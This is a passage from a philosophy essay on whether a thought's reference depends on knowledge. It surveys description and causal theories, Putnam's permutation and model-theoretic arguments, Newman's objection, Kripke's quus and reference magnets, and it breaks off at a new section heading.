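# Whether reference and representational content depend on knowledge

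## What it is for a thought to be about something

A woman looks at a cup on the table and judges that it is empty. Her judgement is about that cup, so whether she is right depends on whether that cup is empty. A second cup from the same set is in the cupboard behind her. Almost any description she could give of how the first cup looks would also fit the second, but the second cup has no bearing on whether she is right. What makes her judgement about the first cup rather than the second?

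Philosophers of mind and language have argued over questions like this for more than a century without settling them. In *The Theory of Reference is Retro-chic*, a post introducing her book *Fixing Reference*, Dickie says she thinks the debate went quiet because fashions changed, and that the old problems all remain. One family of answers appeals to knowledge. On these views, the woman thinks about the cup on the table because she knows that cup, knows which cup it is, or is in a position to learn about it. These proposals are different but easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

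### Aboutness, reference and content

The technical word for aboutness is intentionality, which has no special connection with intending to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. Beliefs, wishes and regrets all have it. Franz Brentano, who put the idea at the centre of the philosophy of mind in 1874, noticed something odd about it, which is that a mental state can be about something that doesn't exist. Anyone can admire Sherlock Holmes, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar to kiss. The woman's case avoids that difficulty because the cup exists, but another remains. Her judgement is a state of hers, yet it seems essential to that state that it concerns a cup some distance away from her.

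"About" also has a loose everyday use. Openshaw's (2018) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Singular Representation*, gives the example "A U.K. prime minister once visited Myanmar". One could say this sentence is about prime ministers, David Cameron, Myanmar or international relations. Rewording it as "Myanmar was once visited by..." can change which answer sounds natural, even though the two versions are true in exactly the same circumstances. A theory of reference needs a more precise notion. Reference is the relation between a word, or a component of a thought, and the thing it stands for, as "that cup" stands for the cup on the table. Representational content is the way a state represents things as being, and the state is accurate if things are that way and inaccurate if they are not. The judgement that the cup is empty and the judgement that it is cracked refer to the same cup but differ in content.

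A singular thought is about a particular thing itself, rather than whatever fits a description. In Openshaw's example, Alice looks at a cat called Leonard and judges that he is hungry. She can also think about the first cat ever born at sea, whichever cat that was, but she could have had the same thought if that cat had never lived. Likewise, the woman in the kitchen could think "the oldest cup in this house is empty" without knowing which cup that is.

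A semantic theory for a language pairs its names with their bearers. Metasemantics is the study of why those pairings hold and not others, and more generally of what gives words and mental states their content. The question about the cup is metasemantic.

### Names, and the world outside the head

Most philosophical work on reference has focused on proper names. According to the description theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) traces to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a speaker who uses a name has some description in mind, and the name refers to whatever uniquely fits it. A stranger may think of David Cameron as the prime minister who called the Brexit referendum and his wife may think of him as "my husband", but both refer to the same man. If the description also gives the name's meaning, the theory explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be news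 to someone, although both names refer to Venus. Saul Kripke objected that names and descriptions behave differently when we talk about what might have been. Cameron might not have called a referendum, but there is no possible situation in which the prime minister who called it did not call it. A descriptivist can reply that the description only determines whom the name refers to and is not part of its meaning. But then the theory loses its explanation of how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be news, and it still faces another of Kripke's objections, that speakers seem to refer to people even when they know too little about them to single them out.

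The causal-chain theory, which Peter Geach, Keith Donnellan and Kripke developed around 1970, explains reference without the description. Someone names a thing, typically while looking at it, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A later speaker refers to the original bearer because her use of the name goes back to that first naming, even if she can say nothing that would identify the bearer and has forgotten where she heard the name. It is hard to say which links in the chain preserve reference. A gardener who names a hedgehog Napoleon got the name from a chain that goes back to the French general, but she then uses it to refer to the hedgehog.

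Neither theory fully explains how the woman's judgement is about the cup in front of her. A descriptivist could add "the one in front of me" to her description, which would exclude the cup in the cupboard, but would then have to explain how she thinks of herself and of the place in front of her. The causal theorist starts the chain with a person looking at a thing and thinking about it, which is what needs explaining. It is not enough to say that the cup causes her judgement, because the lamp above the table and the potter who made the cup also cause it, and she is not thinking about either of them.

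Both theories let the surroundings help settle what a word stands for. Content externalism is the general view that what a thought or word represents depends partly on the thinker's environment and not only on what goes on inside her. The most famous argument for it comes from *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam 1975). Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst just as well, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two apart. Suppose that an English speaker on Earth in 1750 and his counterpart on Twin Earth had exactly the same feelings and inner monologue. Putnam concludes that the word "water" applied to H2O when the Earth speaker used it and to XYZ when his twin did, just as it would two centuries later. People give such a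 word its meaning through samples, so that "water" applies to this stuff and to whatever is the same liquid. Scientists have to discover what counts as the same liquid, and speakers can use the word for centuries before anyone does.

A common objection is that human bodies are largely water, so the two men could not be duplicates. Putnam has other examples that do not depend on what the speakers are made of. In one, he admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are the same, yet his word "elm" applies to elms and his word "beech" to beeches.

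The same argument applies to the woman in the kitchen. Suppose she has a duplicate, who is looking at a duplicate cup in a duplicate kitchen. Nothing inside their heads differs, but each woman's judgment is about her own cup. If one cup has a film of tea at the bottom that neither woman can see, one of them is wrong and the other right. Externalism is mostly a negative result, though. It counts against the idea that inner state alone determines what a thought is about, but it leaves open which relation to the outside world is also needed.

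### Kinds of knowledge

Knowing that the cup is empty is knowing a truth, which philosophers call knowledge-that. Knowing a person or a city seems different, since one can learn any number of truths about Lisbon from books and still not know Lisbon. This knowledge of things is called knowledge-of. French uses *savoir* for knowing truths and *connaître* for knowing things. Russell held that knowledge-of comes first, because one has to know a thing before one can know truths about it.

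Philosophers dispute whether knowledge of things (knowledge-of) is distinct from knowledge of truths (knowledge-that). Duncan (2021), in *Suppose We Know Things*, points out that philosophers typically treat all knowledge as knowledge of truths, although introductory textbooks often list abilities and knowledge of things alongside it. Farkas (2019), in *Objectual Knowledge*, doubts that knowledge of things is distinct from knowledge of truths. If Farkas is right, a theory that rests reference on knowledge-of in fact rests it on knowledge-that, which seems to require a thought that already has its content.

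Knowing which thing something is involves telling it from other things. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, points to an old sense of "know" that survives in "I don't know him from Adam", and illustrates it with twins. Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her for Judy. But if the woman could easily have been Judy's identical twin, Trudy, and Sam would have taken Trudy for Judy too, then he does not know that it is Judy. He may still easily know which of the people on the pavement he is looking at. So "knowing which" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the alternatives, and in ordinary talk these vary with the purpose. "The one on the left" is enough to tell someone washing up which cup to wash, but an insurer would need more. Openshaw therefore treats "knowing what" one is thinking about, in a theory of reference, as a term of art that the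 theory itself has to explain.

The last notion is safety, a condition that many philosophers place on knowledge-that. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed it in that way and been wrong. Goldman supplied the standard illustration, though he did not use the term. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son. He sees a barn in full view and says "That's a barn". His eyesight is excellent and he has had time to look. But he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he would have mistaken any of them for a real one. Goldman expects most people to withdraw the claim that Henry knows, although his belief is true and his evidence is no worse than it would be anywhere else. Goldman explained this by saying that a knower must be able to tell the truth from the relevant alternatives, but he left open which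 alternatives are relevant, and so whether a single fake barn in Sweden would count. The same question arises for safety, over what "easily" means.

Henry does not know that the thing in front of him is a barn, but his belief is still about that barn. Similarly, if the woman were in a shop full of trick cups with false bottoms, looking at the only ordinary cup, her true judgement that it is empty would no longer be safe, but it would still be about that cup. Any tenable version of the knowledge view has to allow for such cases, and for plain false beliefs, so it cannot require that every thought about a thing amount to knowledge.

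### Which comes first

The usual order of explanation begins with content. Suppose a woman has a belief with the content that this cup is empty. Her belief is knowledge if it is true, she has good grounds for it and it is safe. On this view, content is an ingredient of knowledge, so explaining content in terms of knowledge would reverse the proper order.

On the rival view, knowledge helps explain what a thought is about. The woman's judgement is about the cup on the table at least partly because that cup is the thing she knows, or can learn about by looking where she is looking. This may help with the causal theorist's problem about the lamp and the potter. The cup, the lamp and the potter all help cause her judgement, but the way she forms it lets her find out whether the cup is empty and gives her almost no information about the potter.

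An obvious objection is that this is circular, since to know that the cup is empty she must already be thinking of the cup. Different versions of the view allow different replies. Perhaps knowledge of a thing does not presuppose thoughts about it. Perhaps a capacity to gain knowledge is enough, and someone can have the capacity before she has any of the knowledge. Or perhaps the facts about what she thinks and the facts about what she knows are determined together. Al-Khalfa's *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* attributes this last strategy to Donald Davidson and Timothy Williamson. For the sake of argument, the paper itself takes what a speaker knows as given and addresses only how her names get their bearers. It therefore uses knowledge to help explain the content of words, but does not explain the content of the knowledge itself.

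### Four claims

Someone who says that reference depends on knowledge may have any of these in mind:

1. The knowledge-of claim: reference requires knowledge of the object. To think about the cup, the woman must know the cup, roughly as one knows a person. Russell held a very strict version, in which the thinker needs a direct relation to the thing that he called acquaintance.
2. The knowing-which claim: reference requires knowing which object it is. She must be able to tell the cup from the other things she might have been thinking about.
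3. The channel claim: reference requires a channel through which the thinker could gain knowledge of the object. She must have a link to the cup of a kind fit to produce knowledge, such as a clear view or a reliable informant, whether or not it has produced any yet. Gareth Evans, in an early paper that Openshaw quotes, asked for a causal relation in "a type of situation apt for producing knowledge".
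4. The maximization claim: the correct assignment of content is the one that maximizes knowledge. Of all the ways to pair her words and thoughts with things in the world, the right one is the one on which she comes out knowing most. Al-Khalfa, who takes the idea from Williamson in order to criticize it, treats it as an account of what gives a name its bearer. How a listener would work out the bearer is a separate matter.

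Two cases show how the knowledge-of claim and the knowing-which claim differ. Suppose the woman in the kitchen drank from a certain cup yesterday, and today it is on the shelf among eleven others exactly like it. She wonders whether that cup had a crack. She has met the cup, so the knowledge-of claim gives no reason to deny that she is thinking about it. But she can no longer pick it out, and if knowing which takes that ability, then on the knowing-which claim she has only a descriptive thought about whichever cup she used. The results are reversed if she reads about a cup in a museum catalogue that lists its room, case and shelf. She could go and find it, so in one good sense she knows which cup it is. But she has never seen it, and nobody would say that she knows it as one knows a person.

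Suppose she now looks at the cup on the table through distorting goggles that someone has slipped into her glasses case. She takes the cup to be full, green and a foot to the left of where it stands. Looking at nearby objects is generally a good way to learn about them, so a defender of the channel claim can accept that her mistakes are about this cup. A stricter defender might reply that looking through those goggles is not a good way to learn about the cup, and the dispute would then be over how narrowly to describe the channel. If knowing which cup it is requires knowing where it is, she doesn't know which cup it is. Whether she has knowledge of the cup depends on whether merely seeing a thing is a way of knowing it. The only entailment here is from the knowledge-of claim to the channel claim, since anyone who knows the cup must have had some channel to it. The converse does not hold,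 because a channel can be open before anyone has learned anything through it.

The maximization claim ranks candidates, whereas the other claims set tests that a candidate must pass. Suppose the woman has owned a cup for years, calls it Old Blue and knows a great deal about it. Today she mistakes a guest's cup for it and remarks that Old Blue is empty. She has handled both cups, could point to the guest's and find her own, and has ways of learning about each. On an undemanding reading, both cups pass all the tests, so the tests cannot settle which one the name stands for. Maximization is supposed to settle it by comparing how much she would count as knowing if the name stood for her own cup with how much if it stood for the guest's, and choosing the cup with the larger total. But a ranking sets no minimum, so if she knew nothing about any candidate, they would all tie at zero, and it would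 take a further principle to conclude that she was referring to nothing. The knowledge-of claim implies this directly.

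## Why structure and true sentences do not settle what a system is about

The remark about Old Blue could be about either of two cups. Listing every true thing the woman could say about her cup would not settle which one, because no list of true sentences, however long, determines which cup a name refers to. The argument for this is short enough to give in full.

### Three people at a table

Ada, Ben and Cleo are sitting round a table. Ben is on Ada's left, Cleo is on Ben's left and Ada is on Cleo's left. Ada and Ben are doctors and Cleo is not. A small language has a name for each of them and one predicate, "is a doctor". On the normal assignment, each name stands for the person who has that name, and the extension of the predicate (the set of things it applies to) contains Ada and Ben.

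We can now move everything one place to the left, so that "Ada" stands for Ben, "Ben" for Cleo and "Cleo" for Ada. We also replace each member of the predicate's extension with the person on his or her left, so the extension contains Ben and Cleo.

| Expression | Normal assignment | Shifted assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" | Ada | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cleo |
| "Cleo" | Cleo | Ada |
| "is a doctor" | Ada, Ben | Ben, Cleo |
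| "Ada is a doctor" | true | true |
| "Ben is a doctor" | true | true |
| "Cleo is a doctor" | false | false |

"Ada is a doctor" stays true because "Ada" now stands for Ben, and Ben is in the new extension of "doctor". Longer sentences keep their truth values too. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "if" depends only on the truth values of its parts. "Someone is not a doctor" is true on both assignments because Cleo is outside the extension of "doctor" on the first and Ada is outside it on the second.

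The same method works for any number of things. A permutation is a function f that sends each thing in a domain to something in the same domain, never sending two things to the same place and leaving nothing out. Under the new assignment, a name that stood for x stands for f(x), a predicate that applied to x applies to f(x), and a relation that held between x and y holds between f(x) and f(y). Since f never sends two things to the same place, f(x) is in the new extension exactly when x was in the old one, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Since f leaves nothing out, sentences about everything or something keep theirs as well. Three named people can be permuted in six ways, counting the one in which nobody moves, so the normal assignment has five rivals, and with twelve named things it has 479,001,599.

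More description doesn't rule out the shifted assignment. Suppose someone adds that Ada has red hair. The extension of "has red hair" also moves one place to the left, so the predicate applies to anyone whose right-hand neighbour has red hair. That is a peculiar thing to mean by "has red hair", but it doesn't change the truth value of any sentence.

### Proxies, cats and cherries

The American philosopher W. V. Quine used such functions in his account of translation. A proxy function is a one-to-one transformation, defined over everything we take to exist, that we can state explicitly. Quine reinterprets "is a P" as "is the proxy of a P" without changing the wording of any sentence. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument that reference is inscrutable. The proxies can be as strange as one likes. For example, Quine suggested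 letting a cat's name stand for the whole universe minus the cat.

For Quine, the evidence about what people mean consists of the circumstances in which they accept or reject whole sentences, and the logical connections between those sentences. He thought that reinterpreting words as referring to proxies changes neither. A linguist who had recorded every remark a community ever made about cats would then have no ground for deciding whether the community's word refers to cats or to their surroundings. The inscrutability of reference is part of a wider thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, according to which quite different manuals for translating a language can be equally correct, with no fact about which is right.

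Reynolds doubts that the evidence for a sentence and for its proxy translation is the same. If a function sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London, then "London is foggy" is translated as "the proxy of London is such that the thing it is the proxy of is foggy". Someone who found good evidence that Mount Everest never existed would still accept the original sentence but would reject the translation, because she would think that "the proxy of London" stood for nothing. The translation also licenses inferences that the original does not, such as that London has a proxy. So on Quine's own account of the evidence, the two sentences are not evidentially equivalent.

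This is a good objection to Quine's argument from translation, but a weaker one to the permutation result. Reynolds grants that the extra inferences show nothing wrong with the new scheme of reference. They block the step from evidence for translating sentences to a conclusion about what names stand for. A philosopher who never accepted Quine's account of evidence still has to explain what is wrong with the five rivals at the table.

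Perhaps what is wrong is that the meaning of a sentence covers more than whether it happens to be true. If Ada had failed her exams, "Ada is a doctor" would have been false. Hilary Putnam designed an example to survive this reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) sets out. He introduces two invented properties, being a cat\* and being a mat\*. As things actually are, the cats\* are cherries and the mats\* are trees, yet in every possible situation "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value. One way to arrange this goes by cases:

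- Where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees. Both sentences are true.
- Where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats\* are just cats and mats\* are mats. Both are true again.
- Where no cat is on a mat, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are something no cherry ever sits on, such as quarks. Both are false.

A name like "Ada" should stand for the same thing in every situation where that thing exists, and some situations contain Ada but not Ben. This rules out many permutations, but not those that shuffle only things that exist in every situation, as numbers do on many views.

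### A theory that cannot be false

Putnam's model-theoretic argument also has a more ambitious form, which targets metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of what anyone takes it to be. Realists think that even an ideal theory, one that passed every test anybody could devise, might be false. Putnam argues that they are not entitled to think this. He relies mainly on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any consistent set of sentences in standard (first-order) logic has a model, a domain of objects and an assignment on which all the sentences are true.

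Demopoulos and Friedman set out the argument in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Suppose a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observations is true. It then has a model, whose objects may be abstract ones such as numbers. We can choose a model with as many objects as the world contains and pair its objects one to one with the things in the world. We can then let each theoretical word, such as "electron", apply to whichever things are paired with the members of its extension in the model. The theory is true of the world on this assignment, even if nobody has found out anything about electrons.

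A realist who denies that "electron" stands for what the contrived assignment pairs it with must explain what makes some other assignment the intended one. If she can't, the reference of her words is indeterminate, and if the contrived assignment counts, her ideal theory can't be false. Quine accepted that reference is inscrutable, but according to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam regarded this radical indeterminacy as absurd and therefore as a reason to give up metaphysical realism.

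### Newman on pure structure

The mathematician Max Newman made the central point of this argument half a century earlier, while reviewing Russell's theory of perception. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that we know the qualities of our own experiences but only the structure of whatever lies beyond them. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman first defines "structure" precisely. Two sets, each with a relation on it, have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first set stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the second set's relation. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the diagram has the same structure as the group, although its dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

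For anything we don't perceive, Russell's theory requires us to leave out which relation is involved, so we can claim only that some relation with a given structure exists. In one of Newman's examples, four people form a ring, with each knowing exactly two of the others. Four cups in a cupboard, one red, one blue, one green and one white, also form a ring under some relation, because we can define one by listing its pairs: red with blue, blue with green, green with white, and white with red. We can do the same for any four objects. If we are told that the contents of the cupboard form a four-member ring under some relation or other, we therefore learn only that the cupboard contains four things.

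Russell conceded at once. In a letter of April 1928, which Demopoulos and Friedman reprint, he told Newman that the article made it "entirely obvious" that Russell's own claims were "either false or trivial". He added that he had never really meant them. He had assumed all along that certain relations, such as being next to something in space and time, could hold between experiences and things nobody experiences, and that we could perceive these relations. Demopoulos and Friedman find nothing in his later work that explains how, given his theory of knowledge, anyone could have this further knowledge.

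Newman anticipated the objection that a list of pairs isn't a genuine relation. His answer, adapted to the cupboard, is to put labels on the cups. "Bears a label that comes next to this one's in the series" is a genuine relation, and with suitable labels it holds between just the pairs on the list. Russell therefore needed some way to tell important relations from unimportant ones. But if we know only which things the relations hold between, we have no basis for comparing their importance, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as an unanalysable feature of the world. Rudolf Carnap did something close to that in the same year. Faced with a version of the problem in his own system, he introduced "founded" relations, roughly the natural ones that we can experience, as an undefined concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman on this, and it is hard to see an alternative,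 since "founded" doesn't look like a concept of logic.

Lutz (2017), however, in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes knowing that some relations have a certain structure from knowing the particular structure that the world's objects and relations form, and argues that the second kind of knowledge is far from trivial. Newman's objection refutes only the idea that a match of structure is enough by itself to make a representation about its object. A mental map of Lisbon matches Lisbon, but it also matches anything else with enough parts, under some relation or other. The same problem applies to the probes that researchers use to read the internal states of neural networks.

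### Plus and quus

The permuted assignments all make the same sentences true as the normal one does. In Kripke's problem about addition, which he took from his reading of Wittgenstein, the two interpretations give different answers to some sums. Suppose a girl has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a function, "quus", that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done so far is correct whether her "+" stands for plus or for quus. Now she meets 68 + 57. The right answer is 125 if her sign stands for plus and 5 if it stands for quus. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it stand for plus.

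She may reply that she was never guessing from examples, because she learned a procedure of counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the lot. But she has only ever counted smallish heaps, so someone could raise the same doubt about "count". She may also say that she is disposed to answer 125. But her dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers describes a person who is disposed to accept "65 + 78 = 5". That person could mean quus and be applying it correctly, or mean plus and be making a mistake, and her dispositions are the same either way. Another possible reply is that someone who means plus *ought* to answer 143. Chalmers takes that option seriously, but points out that facts about what she ought to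 infer may need grounding in something further.

The sentence "68 + 57 = 125" is true if "+" stands for plus and false if it stands for quus. A complete list of the true sentences containing "+" would therefore rule out quus, but nobody can appeal to such a list, because which sentences belong on it depends on what "+" stands for. Facts about use were meant to settle this, but there are only finitely many of them. This indeterminacy concerns how a rule extends to new cases, and it could be quite local. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* treats the quus function as an example of indeterminacy in fine detail, which might remain even if every radically different translation of a language were wrong.

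### When there is nothing to find out

Philosophers already knew of a similar problem, which is that the evidence can fit more than one hypothesis about the world. The number of dinosaurs was either odd or even, and we will never learn which from fossils. A computer that stimulates the woman's brain might be producing her whole experience of the kitchen. Two physical theories might agree in every prediction, even though one treats space as made of points and the other as made of regions.

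In these cases, as at the table, several candidates fit every fact of a certain kind, and more facts of that kind make no difference. In both, people like to break the tie by choosing the simplest candidate. But most of us think that there was a definite number of dinosaurs, odd or even, whether or not anyone can discover it, since the evidence about dinosaurs didn't create them. (Anti-realists of Michael Dummett's kind hold that we have no warrant to assert even this much.) If, on the other hand, certain facts are what gives the name "Ada" its bearer, and they fit Ben as well as they fit Ada, then there is no further fact about which of them the name stands for, and even an omniscient being would have nothing to report.

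So an argument for semantic indeterminacy, unlike the sceptic's argument, needs the premise that the facts under consideration are all the facts that fix meaning. Quine held that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what observable behaviour reveals. Many philosophers and linguists reject this, and for them the proxy functions show only that the linguist has too little evidence to tell what the speakers are referring to. Putnam's version is harder to dismiss because he doesn't restrict the facts to behaviour, and lets the realist cite any fact she likes.

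Simplicity also plays a different role in each problem. A scientist who prefers the simpler of two theories expects it to be true, and may be wrong. If several assignments of reference fit all the facts of use, there is no independent truth that the simplest one is more likely to match. Its simplicity would have to be part of what makes it correct, and we would need an explanation of how it could be.

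The boundary between the problems is not always sharp. Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson argue that the theory of points and the theory of regions are in essence one theory, written with different basic terms. If they are right, choosing between points and regions is like choosing between notations, and no hidden fact about space makes one choice correct.

### Causes, and "just more theory"

The shifted assignment has one conspicuous defect, which is that people say "Ada" when Ada comes into the room but not when Ben does. It seems reasonable to require that a name stand for something suitably connected with its use.

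Putnam replies that proposals like this are just more theory. Suppose we write the requirement down as "'Ada' stands for the person who prompts uses of 'Ada'". This adds a new relation word, "prompts", which we can reinterpret along with the rest, shifting people but not words. On the normal assignment, "prompts" relates Ada to the name "Ada". On the shifted one, it relates Ben to that name, since Ben is on Ada's left. If "stands for" shifts in the same way, the sentence is true on both assignments, so the requirement does not exclude the shifted one.

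Michael Devitt and David Lewis replied that a constraint on reference is a condition the assignment has to meet, not a sentence that has to come out true. Ben does not prompt uses of "Ada", and reinterpreting the word "prompts" does not change that. Michael Resnik sharpened the point by noting that Putnam's argument works only if, whenever a model meets a condition, the theory can express a corresponding condition. This is false, because one condition on a model is that it make all the theory's sentences true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory strong enough for elementary arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences.

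Putnam thought the realist was begging the question by assuming that her own words "refers" and "causes" picked out the relations she had in mind. If every word is in doubt, hers are too, but so are Putnam's, and he needs "refers" to have its normal meaning to state his conclusion. Reynolds makes a related point against defenders of Quine: if they answer every objection by reinterpreting it, they may avoid defeat, but they give nobody a reason to abandon the ordinary view of reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an apparent consensus that Lewis and Resnik are right. It adds that Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have defended Putnam in more sophisticated ways, but leaves open whether they succeed.

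If the reply succeeds, the realist may appeal to causes, but it doesn't follow that causes are enough to settle reference. Numbers have no effects, so a causal constraint doesn't rule out permuting them among themselves. Where there are causes, there are too many to single out one referent, as in the example of the cup, where the lamp and the potter were causes too. Still, the constraint does rule out some interpretations. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) argues that, given the causal dependencies in how people use words, only rather exceptional proxy functions are compatible with their behaviour, and tentatively concludes that there are facts about reference after all.

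### Reference magnets

Lewis used the reply to Putnam but did not believe that causation was the missing constraint. On his view, as Chalmers explains it, causation matters because of what speakers believe about their words. People who hear the relevant stories judge that "Gödel" refers to whoever is responsible for our use of the name, so "the person responsible for our use of 'Gödel'" is another description they associate with it. Lewis concluded from Putnam's argument that words can't *all* get their reference from associated descriptions, so something outside the speakers' theory must help determine reference.

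His candidate was naturalness. The perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones of physics, and other properties are more natural the more easily they can be defined in terms of these. The correct assignment is the one that best combines naturalness with fit to what speakers hold true. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, as if natural properties attracted words. On this view "gold" stands for the element, not for the class of gold together with fool's gold, and "plus" stands for addition, not for a function that changes its rule at 57. The shifted assignment at the table still gives each name an ordinary person to stand for, but its predicate applies to people whose right-hand neighbour is a doctor. Being a doctor is not a property of fundamental physics, but it is presumably more natural than having a doctor on one's right.

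Chalmers accepts that naturalness plays some part in reference, but objects to the claim that it does so independently of how speakers think. "Mass" seems to require a natural referent, "weight" less so, and "Canberra" hardly at all. These differences follow our own attitudes towards mass, weight and Canberra, which suggests that the requirement comes from us.

He then asks what happens when naturalness conflicts with the considered judgements of speakers who know all the relevant facts except those about meaning. If naturalness can override those judgements, "Europe" might stand for a neat rectangle, and everybody who has drawn the continent's borders would be wrong about where Europe is, which nobody has much reason to believe. If naturalness never overrides them, it matters only when it is already part of the speakers' own conception of what the word stands for, as in "the natural kind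 that plays such-and-such a role", so it is redundant as an additional, outside factor.

This argument is persuasive against a magnetism that overrides speakers, but weaker against one that only breaks ties, and the permutation argument produces a tie. Chalmers considers the tie-breaking version. He notes that if naturalness is the only outside constraint and our descriptions always reflect it, then it needs to settle the reference of only one word, "natural", and theory can settle the reference of the others. He calls the resulting picture aesthetically pleasing but odd. That doesn't refute it, and he allows naturalness a limited role where a speaker is irrational or her dispositions don't settle what she refers to.

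Chalmers sees a more serious gap in Lewis's assumption that words come with associated theories. Something has to connect the word "electron" with beliefs about electrons, and naturalness can't do that. Chalmers suggests that the word's role in inference makes the connection, and for the most basic concepts he looks to acquaintance or conscious experience. He admits that appealing to acquaintance explains little without an account of what acquaintance is.

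### The brain in the vat

Putnam also turned a limit on reference against the sceptic. Imagine a brain in a tank of nutrients, with computers feeding it experiences exactly like those of the woman in the kitchen. In the version Putnam preferred there have never been any ordinary people, so the brain has spent its whole existence like this. It has no way to tell, and the sceptic infers that the woman has none either. Putnam's reply starts from the externalism of the Twin Earth argument:

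1. A word stands for vats only if its user has the right sort of connection with vats.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has no such connection. If its word "vat" stands for anything, it stands for something in the computers' simulation.
3. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false, because it isn't a simulated brain in a simulated vat.
4. When someone who is not in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", her thought is false as well.

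The sentence is false whoever thinks it, and Putnam concluded that we could not be brains in vats.

The main objection to this conclusion is that the brain's thought can be false even though the brain is in a vat, because by Putnam's own account it isn't the thought that the brain is in a vat. To get from "my sentence is false" to "I am not in a vat", the woman needs to know that "vat" in her language refers to vats, which is hard to establish without first knowing that she isn't a brain in one. One can also consistently hold that one might be in a vat and that one couldn't think so if one were. Similarly, a person can be in a dreamless sleep but can't think, while in it, that they are.

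The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better version of the argument, adapted from Michael McKinsey. It covers every situation in which I have much the same cognitive abilities as I have now. In each of them, I can see that having a body implies not being a brain in a vat, so I have the concept of a brain in a vat. Externalism implies that a brain in a vat lacks that concept, so I am not a brain in a vat in any of these situations. The reasoning is valid, but a sceptic can ask why we should think it covers the situations that worry her. If externalism is true, a brain in a vat can't think about vats, so it doesn't have the same abilities as I do, and the opening restriction already excludes it.

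Even if it succeeds, Putnam's vat argument rules out only some vat scenarios. A woman whose brain was put in a vat last night learned her words among real vats and cups, so she can truly think that she is in a vat. The argument's first step also relies on the kind of causal constraint that Putnam elsewhere dismissed as "just more theory". He can use that constraint against realists who accept it, but anyone who cites the vat argument as a positive result about reference must first answer the model-theoretic argument. The vat argument does show that the two kinds of underdetermination are connected. A sceptical hypothesis competes with common sense only for someone who can think it, so the sceptic has to assume that some of her thoughts have determinate content.

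### Breaking the tie is the easy part

A relation that singles out one assignment is easy to find. For example, the names at the table, taken in alphabetical order, could stand for the people from heaviest to lightest. If no two people weigh the same, this rule gives each name exactly one bearer. Putnam can't reinterpret the rule away, because it is a condition on the assignment and not a sentence in a theory. But the rule is worthless as an account of reference, because nothing about speaking or thinking gives anyone a reason to care who is heaviest. A theory of reference needs both a relation that singles out one assignment and a reason why that relation, unlike weight, bears on what a thought is about.

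Carnap had no such reason for his founded relations, so Newman's complaint about unanalysable importance applies to them well. Lewis's view has more support, since anyone trying to describe the world has some interest in its real divisions, but Chalmers can say that this interest is part of the describer's theory. Causation explains why people say "Ada" when they do, but it explains equally well why the lamp and the potter figure in the history of a thought about a cup. Others propose knowledge as the relation, either as a test that each object must pass or, in Williamson's version, as a tie-breaker between whole assignments. They can offer a different sort of reason, which is that people can use a thought about a thing to find out what that thing is like. They must then describe the knowledge without assuming that the thought already has its object.

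## The argument that reference rests on knowledge of things

The argument for the knowledge-of claim, on which the woman in the kitchen can think about the cup only if she knows it, has four steps:

1. To judge something of an object, a person must have that object in mind.
2. No description, however detailed, is enough to give her one particular object in mind.
3. So she needs a relation to the object that doesn't depend on a description.
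4. The best candidate for that relation is knowledge of the object.

If the argument works, a person's basic judgements about things depend on her knowledge of those things. She can then build other thoughts out of the basic ones, such as a thought about the oldest cup in the house.

The steps come from different philosophers. Russell held a strong version of the first step. As Openshaw reports, he thought it obvious that nobody can make a judgement without knowing what the judgement is about. Gareth Evans later developed this requirement as Russell's Principle. Russell also held the fourth step, since the knowledge he had in mind was knowledge of things. The second step comes from P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959), though Strawson meant it only for descriptions in purely general terms. Tyler Burge accepts the third, but requires only "contextual, nonconceptual relations" to the object,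 which need not be knowledge. David Kaplan said only that he was "not entirely unsympathetic" to the view that a singular thought about a thing requires knowledge of it.

### The duplicate kitchen

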